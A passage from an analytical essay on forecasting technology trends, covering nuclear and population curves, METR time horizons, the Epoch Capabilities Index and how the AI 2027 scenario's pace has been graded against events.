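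Wagenvoort discusses nuclear energy as a technology disrupted from outside. The disruptions include the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, but American reactor orders had collapsed before the first of them. The oil crisis of 1973 had slowed the growth of electricity demand, high interest rates made slow construction expensive, and costs were already rising. It's hard to say how much each of these mattered.

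Saturation fits the nuclear capacity figures best, although the market was far from full. World electricity use more than doubled between 1990 and 2020. Cost and politics set the ceiling, but both can change, and China is now building about half of the reactors under construction worldwide. In the model of Catalan solar panels, outside influences could slow adoption without changing its ceiling. If such an influence holds growth near zero for 30 years, we can't tell from the data whether growth has reached a ceiling or is in a very long pause.

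### World population

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population, which ran from the time of Christ to 1958. Their result was

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" fits a formula to almost two thousand years of world population estimates, with a typical error of about 7%. The formula gives an infinite population on the date in the title, with an uncertainty of five and a half years either way. In the formula, population is almost inversely proportional to the time left before that date, so each doubling takes about half of the time left. The paper argues that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population copes better with natural hazards and grows faster. It calculates that Napoleon, with the evidence available in his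 day, could have predicted the date to within 30 years.

The formula did well for a long time. Umpleby's 1987 paper was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. But the percentage growth rate had peaked in 1968, whereas a hyperbola requires it to keep rising. By 1994 the formula needed growth of about 3% a year, and the actual rate was about 1.5%. Population had grown faster than the formula in the 1960s, and that lead took a quarter of a century to disappear. Anyone who compared only population levels during that time would have found no shortfall, though the pattern of growth had already changed.

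The table shows the predictions a time stretch would have given once population fell behind the formula. The pace is how far population had moved along the formula's path since 1960, relative to the time that had passed, based on United Nations estimates.

| Mid-year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Pace since 1960 | Stretched date for infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 0.91 | 2034 |
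| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 0.80 | 2044 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.8 | 0.72 | 2053 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 | 0.67 | 2060 |

Each of these stretches puts the date about 33 years ahead. If the multiplier keeps falling and the end date keeps receding, the curve has the wrong shape. This took a decade or two to become clear, and in 2000 a pace of 0.91 would have looked like a small delay.

Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?* blames the model's failure on its omission of finite resources. That is doubtful, because population growth slowed while food per person was rising. The main cause was that families had fewer children. Alexander's *1960* (2019) gives a better explanation. Previously, more people produced more technology, which supported more people. In the 1960s that loop weakened, and industrial machinery only partly made up for the missing people. Alexander suggests that AI could restore the loop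 by turning money into researchers directly. That would bring back accelerating growth in technology, but not in the number of people.

### Steps and plateaus in a wider sample

These four histories were chosen because progress slowed in each, so they can't show how often a slowdown lasts or worsens. A forecaster who looked only at them would expect almost every slowing trend to disappoint further. That forecast would have been wrong for disks in the 1990s and flash memory after 2012. Estimating how common plateaus are requires a sample chosen without regard to slowdowns.

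Sood and colleagues chose six markets (outdoor lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries) and followed the competing technologies in each, for a total of 25 technologies and 804 yearly observations. Each observation is the best performance of any product on sale that year, on the measure that mattered most to customers, such as lumens per watt for lamps.

Their step-and-wait model assumes that performance stays flat, jumps, and stays flat again. One part of the model forecasts the size of the next jump and the other forecasts the wait. Without the adjustments for outside factors, the forecast wait reduces to

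expected wait = (A + total of past waits) / (B + number of past steps)

The researchers estimate A and B from the other technologies. Using them has the same effect as adding B steps, taken over A years, to the technology's own record. If A is 8 and B is 2, a technology that has taken three steps, each after a one-year wait, has an expected wait of (8 + 3)/(2 + 3), or 2.2 years. As its own record grows, the other technologies affect the estimate less.

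The full model also accounts for factors such as a technology's age and number of competitors. Newer technologies took larger steps after shorter waits, while those with more competitors took smaller steps after longer waits. Average waits ranged from about 15 months for magnetic storage to nearly 20 years for incandescent bulbs.

To test the model, the researchers hid the last five years of each record and forecast them with nine methods, one of which assumed that performance would not change. The table gives the median error for some of the methods when they used no outside factors.

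| Method | Median error (log scale) | As a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Step-and-wait | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| No change | 0.24 | 1.27 |
| Logistic curve | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Gompertz curve | 0.31 | 1.36 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 1.57 |

Assuming no progress for five years gave more accurate forecasts than every other method except step-and-wait, and much more accurate ones than the exponential. Adding the outside factors cut the step-and-wait error to 0.13 and the exponential's to 0.30. With those factors included, step-and-wait gave the best or joint best forecast for 10 of the 25 technologies.

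This is some evidence that plateaus are common, but the way performance was measured makes them more likely to appear. A record of the best product on sale can only stay level or jump, even if laboratories are improving steadily. The test also covers a single five-year period, mostly 2005 to 2009, and the median hides large misses. For LED lamps, every method in the technology-by-technology comparison was wrong by a factor of three or more.

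This result may differ from the cost hindcasts, in which extending a recent trend worked well, because those forecasts used only the latest five yearly changes, while the exponential here reflects each technology's whole earlier record. Prices also tend to change every year, so they have fewer plateaus to forecast.

When a technology advances in steps, its pace multiplier depends heavily on when it is measured. Suppose a forecast has performance doubling smoothly every two years, and the technology does double every two years, but in single jumps. At month 23 it has made no progress, so the multiplier is zero. At month 25 the multiplier is 0.96. A reliable figure requires measuring over several steps, which means a few years for magnetic storage and many decades for incandescent bulbs.

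The step-and-wait formula doesn't solve this problem, because it counts from the last step and ignores how long the current wait has lasted. Once a plateau outlasts the expected wait, the formula predicts a date for the next step that has already passed. This is also when a forecaster most needs to know whether the technology has stalled.

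## What measured AI trends show

Growth in clock speeds and disk density fell below its own past rate, so the slowdown was visible without a forecast. METR's series of time horizons and Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, allow the same check for AI. Neither showed a slowdown by November 2026.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark each one as passed or failed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to finish each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's human time. (This kind of average gives one very slow attempt less weight.) An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that let it act by itself, then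 tries each task six times. For each agent, METR fits a curve of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a human t minutes, a is higher for more capable agents, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. An agent with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6 has a time horizon of 128 minutes. Its predicted chance of success is 65% on a 64-minute task and 35% on a 256-minute one.

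The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, which is usually several times less than a person would need. It also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR estimates each model's horizon without using its release date, then plots the horizons against release dates, so the method does not force the points to follow an exponential.

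### How fast the horizon has doubled

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR (January 2026) remeasured 14 models on a revised task set, expanded from 170 to 228 tasks. The table gives the doubling times in days.

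| Period | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

(METR did not remeasure models from before 2023, so the top figure on the right uses the old estimates for them.)

Growth sped up on both sets of tasks. On the revised tasks, the pace since 2024 is 2.2 times the average for the whole period. That figure depends on few models, and the gap between the columns shows how imprecise such measurements are. Mostly because the tasks changed, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, GPT-5's rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened by about a fifth. A measured pace of 0.8 may therefore reflect only METR's choice of tasks.

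METR also treats the human time for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in those times and for people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

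An error that multiplies every horizon by 2.3 moves the whole line up on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The shift equals 1.2 doublings, or about three and a half months of progress at the recent rate. Someone who compared a single horizon with a forecast could mistake this error for a fixed delay or a head start. ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might change the slope. If METR's strongest professionals did the hardest tasks, those tasks look shorter than they are, and the horizon has grown faster than METR estimates.

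In 2025, AI progress fell short of some expectations even though it had not slowed down. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published that August, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled having found arguments for very fast progress fairly compelling. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then, but the newly released GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt still estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically, which made progress about 50% faster than its long-run rate.

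### Where the series ran out of tasks

In 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks, which made their horizons hard to measure. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours on the revised tasks, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

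With so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis affect the results more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake in its curve-fitting had lowered the latest models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' horizons by less. On 8 May it added Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some of the new tasks would take people far longer, and some are more open-ended. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that called for judgment. For example, METR asked models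 to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

### A paper that predicted a plateau

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania wrote *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, the February 2026 paper that placed the fastest growth in June 2025. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 frontier models in METR's original data, the latest of which was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025.

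The fit implies a ceiling of about three and a half hours, twice the level at the turning point. METR had measured 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released that July.

The logistic curve has an average squared error of 27 squared minutes, against 340 for METR's exponential, so the typical misses are about 5 and 18 minutes. The paper acknowledges that this comparison isn't fair. It favours the logistic curve because the Pennsylvania team fitted that curve to the horizon in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, missing GPT-4's five-minute horizon by four minutes adds only 16 to the total squared error, although it is a mistake of 80%. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute horizon by 10% adds about 300. The logistic fit therefore depends mostly on the last few models.

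The team's explanation of the plateau is more interesting than the single curve. It splits capability into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The base part covers what a model gains from its size and training data. The reasoning part covers later training that teaches the model to work through a problem step by step, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Each part follows its own S-curve, with a fitted turning point of 21 November 2024 for the base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Their product stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off, unless a new breakthrough as large as reasoning occurs.

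The paper proves a general result for a simplified version of this model, in which several equally steep S-curves start one after another. Their product grows exponentially until the first curve reaches its turning point. Its percentage growth rate then keeps falling as each curve levels off in turn, and growth stops when the last one does. Overall growth can look strong during this phase because newer curves are still rising. The growth rate of METR's horizons, by contrast, rose after 2024. The fitted model can accommodate that rise because it allows reasoning to improve faster than the base did.

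### What later models did

METR measured Opus 4.5 at 4.8 hours in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. That is above the implied ceiling, but it was weak evidence because the interval ran from under two hours to 21. Opus 4.6, which METR added on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, is much harder to reconcile with the ceiling, because even the lower end of its interval is above three and a half hours. At seven months per doubling, the rise from about five hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6 should have taken almost nine months, but it took two and a half.

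The two-part model also predicted poorly. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a seven-month doubling time gives a time horizon of roughly six hours by July 2026. Opus 4.6 reached about twice that five months earlier. METR's old tasks can't measure what happened after July, but the November results don't show a plateau.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the paper as its main example of a recurring mistake, which is to assume that an exponential is flattening at the moment someone analyzes it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog and co-wrote *AI 2027*, accepts that every exponential must eventually flatten. His other examples are forecasts of solar power and United Nations projections of birth rates, which kept predicting that a steady decline was about to level off.

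For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander suggests defaulting to Lindy's Law, which says the trend will last about as long again as it already has. AI's rapid scaling began around 2019, so the rule gives another seven years, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander also says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, which for METR's trend was around 2024. As of late 2026, that gives about three more years, with a 40% chance of a change within two. The change could be a further speed-up rather than a slowdown.

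The paper claimed less than this criticism suggests. It describes continued exponential growth as plausible, states that its aim was to show how fragile such forecasts are, and proposes using later data to test which model predicts better. So far METR's exponential has predicted better, though progress has been faster than even it forecast.

### What an extra minute is worth

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 with the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Their paper, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaces log₂(t) in the formula with a curve that can bend but never falls as tasks get longer, and uses the same curve for every AI system.

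A more complex version also gives each task its own hidden difficulty, so that two one-hour tasks can differ, and accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. If attempts were independent, as METR's method assumes, an agent would get the same result on every attempt at a task about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%, so six attempts provide much less information than six independent tests would.

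Nguyen and Fithian fitted each version to four fifths of the groups of related tasks and used it to predict the results on the rest. Both versions predicted better than METR's approach on all 12 accuracy measures, but for most individual AI systems the improvement was too small to be sure of.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The new method changes the horizons most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4, and moves some of those horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. It barely changes the horizons of the strongest models.

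The flat stretch makes it harder to tell exponential from superexponential growth. If an AI system's ability rose at a constant speed, its horizon would grow quickly through the flat stretch and then more slowly, so a chart of horizons would show a burst of progress that didn't happen in ability. The best models crossed this stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so METR's tasks could explain part of the speed-up it dates to 2024.

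Growth above 30 minutes is a cleaner test, and it shows that the flat stretch can't explain the whole speed-up. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later. That is 3.6 doublings, or one about every 100 days. Even if the true horizon for Opus 4.6 were only 5.3 hours, the lower end of its interval, the doubling time would be about 150 days.

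Nobody knows how difficulty rises with length beyond the longest current tasks, which take people about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there may be new stretches where it rises slowly, which would make steady progress look superexponential, or steeply, which would make it look like saturation. Four differently shaped curves already fit METR's results about equally well, and adding longer tasks won't separate them unless researchers also know how hard those tasks are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth seen so far. When they plotted ability directly and rescaled it, the result matched METR's horizons almost exactly.

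### Why benchmarks level off and the Epoch index doesn't

Most benchmarks report the share of questions a model gets right, which cannot exceed 100%. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item-response theory, the statistics that let examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. In the simplest form of the theory, each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D, and

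expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(C − D))

A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce the known scores. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, as long as the sets of benchmarks used to test different models overlap enough.

The formula also explains why a single benchmark levels off. Suppose capability rises by 2 units every year, and researchers have two benchmarks, one with a difficulty of 4 and the other with a difficulty of 8.

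| Year | Capability | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 2 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 6 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 8 | 98% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.8% | 88% |

The easier benchmark gains 38 points in year 3, 10 in year 4 and fewer than 2 in year 5, though capability never slows. Viewed alone, its scores would form a standard S-curve. The harder benchmark starts rising quickly just as the easier one flattens, so it makes sense to check a harder test before concluding that AI has reached a limit.

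Scores near the top are also imprecise. Two lucky guesses could raise a score from 97 to 99 out of 100, which under this formula counts as about the same gain in capability as going from 50 to 75. Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also keep scores from reaching 100%. METR ran into the same problem because time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but the fixed set of tasks used to measure them only goes up to a certain length.

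In a September 2026 note on the index, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. This steady rise can accompany exponential growth in time horizons, as long as longer tasks keep getting harder at the same rate. Each extra point of capability multiplies a model's odds of success by a constant factor, and so does each doubling of the horizon in METR's formula.

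In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, beating the 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new score was higher than the trend among reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra predicted. One or two scores above a trend line are weak evidence of faster growth, but they count against a slowdown.

Epoch AI doesn't tie its index to human working time, so it's unclear what a gain of 14 points means in practice, whereas a 12-hour horizon has a rough everyday meaning. The index also reflects whichever benchmarks researchers have built, and most of those are tests that a program can mark.

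### A jump or a steeper slope

METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities improved about twice as fast after October 2025 also comes from this index. According to Cotra, the measurement uses an internal version called AECI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump in progress, with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old speed. The unreleased models that METR could see are hard to reconcile with this explanation, because they continue to improve faster than the old trend. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well.

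A one-off jump brings later milestones forward by a fixed amount, the reverse of a fixed delay, but only a steeper slope changes the speed of progress from then on. If progress returns to its old speed of 14 points a year after a jump, a milestone 28 points ahead is still 24 months away. With a slope 1.63 times as steep, the wait is about 15 months, and with a doubled slope it is 12.

AECI scores exist for only a few unreleased models, so the claim that progress has sped up is much better supported than any particular estimate of the speedup.

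### Which readings of a slowdown fit

Saturation has the least support. Researchers had fitted only one ceiling to METR's time horizons, and the horizons passed it within weeks. The Epoch index was still setting records in November. A higher ceiling may exist, since it is hard to tell from early data where a curve will level off.

Between early 2025 and early 2026, METR's record time horizon on its revised tasks rose from 60 minutes to 121, 214, 320 and then about 720. No more than four months separated each record-setting model from the next, so the trend has none of the pauses that a fixed delay would cause.

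Simple time scaling fits the measured trend only as a compression. If the horizon grew at one steady rate until 2024 and at a faster steady rate afterwards, the later path is the earlier one compressed in time, with a pace multiplier of about 2 against the long-run average. A forecaster who had extrapolated the seven-month doubling time would have needed to move milestones earlier.

AI progress may have entered a new growth regime, but METR's data are not enough to confirm it. Doubling times would be shorter in later periods whether growth switched once to a faster exponential in 2024 or has been continuously superexponential. After a single switch, the doubling time should hold steady. The doubling time of 100 days from early 2025 to early 2026 fits that pattern, since it is close to METR's figures for the whole period since 2024. However, the AECI results since October 2025 suggest a further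 speed-up.

The strongest argument for a slowdown is that AI lags at work that is hard to check, and that this lag is a bottleneck. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because a program can tell whether an answer is right. A program can't check the choice of a research direction in the same way. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

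Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam converts Epoch scores into time horizons at 80% success, which gives 26.7 hours for the best model at the start of September. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for research tasks inside the company (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

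Most of that gap is a difference in level, not a slowdown. Internal research tasks are messier than METR's, and 26.7 hours is beyond the range in which METR trusts its own measurements. Naam's more relevant finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is too short to establish a trend, but if the gap keeps widening, milestones that depend on messy work should move later, while those that depend on checkable tasks should stay where they are.

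## Grading published AI forecasts against events

METR's time horizons and Epoch's index rose at least as fast in 2025 and 2026 as before, but AI still fell behind the schedule in *AI 2027*. Its writers treated the delay as a time stretch, and they published enough of their grades for outsiders to check how well a single pace describes events.

### From a grade to a date

The AI Futures Project first graded its scenario in February 2026, using evidence up to the end of 2025. If events are roughly following the original path, its method stretches the rest of a forecast according to the measured pace. The group judged that they were, gave each of 15 numerical predictions a pace multiplier, and arrived at about 0.65 overall.

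The scenario starts in April 2025 and has coding automated early in 2027 and superintelligence arriving by the end of that year. January and December 2027 are 21 and 33 months after the start. Dividing those intervals by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which moves the dates to December 2027 and June 2029. The group therefore gave a range of late 2027 to mid-2029, then moved it later because it expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

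The result depends slightly on which month is used for the milestone. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that a 65% pace would bring the Automated Coder in 2028, not late 2027. That is consistent with an original date of March 2027, when the forecast behind the scenario has AI surpassing the best human coders. March 2027 is 23 months after April 2025, and at a 65% pace those 23 months become 35 (23/0.65), which moves the milestone to March 2028.

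The choice between a stretch and a fixed delay matters much more. At a pace of 0.65, nine months of real time cover just under six months of the scenario, so by the end of 2025 real progress had reached the point the scenario had reached in late September, about three months behind. If the delay stayed at three months, coding automation would arrive in April 2027 and superintelligence around April 2028. A stretch based on the same evidence puts them eight and nearly fifteen months later, respectively.

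### Six indicators, six paces

If a single level of capability drove the whole scenario, every indicator would show roughly the same multiplier. The table shows how much the multipliers differed and when coding automation would arrive if the entire scenario ran at each indicator's pace.

| Indicator | Pace | Coding automation at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the leading company | about 1.16 | October 2026 |
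| Time horizons, corrected curve | 1.04 | December 2026 |
| Time horizons, curve first published | 0.66 | November 2027 |
| Valuation of the leading company | 0.44 | March 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.19 | 2034 |
| AI's speed-up of AI software research | 0.17 | 2035 |

The SWE-bench figure is the share of the predicted gain that had happened by the end of August 2025. The other figures come from the group's grading, although the revenue figure is inferred. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, Eli Lifland, one of the graders, gave 0.44 for valuation and 0.80 for the average of valuation and revenue, which implies 1.16 for revenue.

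SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source Python projects. The scenario forecast that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points out of 13. Much of the shortfall comes from the choice of starting point. The public leaderboard stood at about 65% when the scenario came out and 75% by July, half the gain needed to reach 85%. Anthropic also reported scores for which a model makes several attempts and a program picks the best one. Those rose from 70.3% to 80.2%, two thirds of the gain needed. The pace on this one benchmark over one summer is therefore 0.19, 0.5 or 0.67, depending on which scores the grader counts.

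The two grades for time horizons differ because the curve first published contained an error. The forecast for the rest of 2026 is also ambiguous. A central trajectory from the original timelines model has the horizon at 80% success reaching about three working weeks by the end of the year. A trajectory that the group made by hand in its newer model, also meant to run at *AI 2027* speed, reaches about a working year. That is roughly 17 times longer, or four doublings, so a measurement that is on schedule for the first trajectory could be far behind the second.

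OpenAI's annualised revenue (the latest month times 12) was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than the scenario's leading company did. But valuations mostly change when investors agree a new funding round, so they rise in steps. By the spring of 2026, Lifland judged that valuations were about on trend. The scenario's figure for April was $1 trillion.

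### The revised starting point for uplift

*Second Thoughts* argued that the most important indicator, uplift, did worst. Uplift is how much AI speeds up AI research. In the scenario, faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research further. If uplift ran at only 17% of the predicted pace, the 65% average would overstate how well the forecast did on its most important part.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that most of the shortfall came from a change in their estimate of uplift in early 2025. Kokotajlo explained on the AI Futures Project blog that the group had written the scenario before METR's randomised trial of AI coding tools, in which experienced developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI. After the trial, the group decided that its early-2025 estimate had been too high. Its revised estimate of uplift at the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate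 for the start of the year.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a group forecasts that AI's speed-up of research will double in nine months, from 12% to 24%. Nine months later, it finds that the speed-up is 14% and decides that the true starting figure was 6%. Measured from the old starting figure, the speed-up has grown by 2 of the 12 forecast percentage points, or 0.17 of the forecast pace. But measured from the true starting figure, it has more than doubled, which is slightly better than forecast. It began nine months behind the forecast and is now about seven months behind.

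On a logarithmic scale, a lower starting point with the same slope amounts to a fixed delay. So if Kokotajlo is right that the slope was about as expected, stretching the timeline by the uplift grade would be a serious mistake. The critic still has a point, because uplift is very hard to measure. Lifland called the estimate an educated guess, and a group that has been wrong about the level could also be wrong about the slope. In its August 2026 update, the group still rated the pace of uplift well below the pace of most other indicators, partly because of the same revision.

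### What the average hides

Seven of the 15 predictions in the February grading concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. The exception was the size of the largest training run. The group guessed that no company had done one substantially larger than the run for GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives computing power nearly half the weight. The group preferred to average within each category first and then across categories, because it saw the main uncertainty as how much capability a given amount of computing power produces.

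That's a sensible argument, but the choice has a large effect on the dates.

| Averaging method | Pace | Coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across categories, lowest figure | 0.58 | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| Headline figure | 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| Mean of the 15 predictions | 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of the 15 predictions | 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |

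The choice of average moves the date for superintelligence by 17 months without any change in the evidence. Worse, none of these averages describes a typical indicator very well, because the individual paces run from 0.17 to 1.16. An average is useful if the indicators are noisy measurements of the same thing, but these seem to measure different things, and some of them, such as revenue, depend on what customers will pay as well as on what AI can do.

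### The August grading

On 16 August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second assessment, which put the pace at roughly 70 to 90%. Taking 75% as the working figure, the AI Futures Project calculated the date of the Automated Coder in decimal years:

(2027 − 2025.25) × (1/0.75) + 2025.25 = 2027.58

This is mid-2027. The ends of the range give March 2027 at 90% and October 2027 at 70%.

The grades rose from 65% to 75% or more of the scenario's pace, but this shows that AI progress sped up only if the two grades are comparable. If they were, a pace of 0.65 would have covered 5.9 months of the scenario by the end of 2025, and a pace of 0.75 would have covered 12.4 months by the middle of August 2026. The difference is 6.5 months of the scenario in 7.5 months of real time, a pace of 0.87 for 2026 alone. The same calculation gives 0.76 for the bottom of the August range and 1.2 for the top.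 A simple stretch would then fit poorly because the multiplier would be rising, and a forecaster would do better to use the recent pace than the average since 2025.

The grades aren't comparable. In August the group removed old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025 and the computing power figures for late 2025. It skipped its prediction for the computing budget of the leading Chinese company, for lack of data, and split uplift into separate estimates for public and internal AI systems. Removing SWE-bench would tend to raise the average, while removing computing power figures that were on pace could lower it, and the combined effect isn't obvious without the group's spreadsheet. Dropping expired predictions is reasonable if the aim is to know how things stand now, but it means the rise from 65% can't be treated as a measurement of acceleration.

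The group's largest miss in August was on a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI, which had not risen. One of the forecasters later accepted that it might have been better to leave this category out. Public attention doesn't make AI capabilities improve faster, so it is some evidence about the scenario but very little about its dates.

### Deciding that events are roughly on track

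In the same August update, Kokotajlo defends the stretch by saying that things are still roughly on track for *AI 2027*, just a bit slower. Someone who accepts this can use the pace as one estimate among several. Kokotajlo did so cautiously, moving the date for the Automated Coder one month earlier because of the 75% figure, which he noted agreed fairly well with his other forecasting methods.

Nobody has specified which outcomes "roughly on track" would rule out. The qualitative predictions for 2025 mostly held up. AI agents that could shop and manage spreadsheets appeared but struggled to find wide use, while specialised coding agents began to change how programmers work. The February grading also found misses, including the gap between American companies, where the leader was 0 to 2 months ahead instead of the 3 to 9 months in the scenario.

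The largest qualitative miss in August concerned China. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and gives them priority for computing power, but the group saw no sign of this. A time stretch would explain the miss, because July 2026 is 15 months into the scenario, and at a pace of 0.75 the event wouldn't be due until December. This is also a weakness of the method, since a forecaster with a low enough pace multiplier can always describe a wrong prediction as a late one. A stretch can't explain an event that comes too early.

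*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent record of 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario, reported in April 2026 that security events were running ahead of schedule, even though many benchmarks and computing projects were late. Anthropic had said that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws by itself. In the scenario, a model called Agent-2 has this kind of ability in early 2027. If the timeline is stretched to fit progress at 0.65 times the forecast pace, that date moves to around the end of 2027, about 20 months after the real event.

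The tracker's overall results are weaker evidence than this example. It marks 27 of the 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track and only four as behind. The rest are either too early to test or just starting to appear. The labels are judgements based on evidence that AI agents gather. Still, hacking ability arriving about a year early counts against the idea that a single time stretch fits the whole scenario.

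### Stretching after three and a half months

*Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, a July 2025 post, doubled the scenario's timeline when only 13% of the time to its target milestone had passed. It relied on SWE-bench Verified and on OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks such as editing a spreadsheet. The scenario's writers expected OSWorld scores to rise from 38% to 65% by the end of August, but the best score in mid-July was 45.2%. If the forecast rise was steady, that score was due after about 1.3 months. Because 3.5 months had passed, progress was running at 0.38 times the forecast pace. Applying that pace to the whole scenario would have put coding automation in late 2029.

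By 3 October an agent built on GPT-5 had scored 70%. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reported that result and concluded that the scenario was running late "by weeks, not months". The target was passed after at most six months instead of five, so the pace was at least 0.83 times the scenario's. At that pace, coding automation would arrive by May 2027. The date implied by this one benchmark had moved by two and a half years in eleven weeks.

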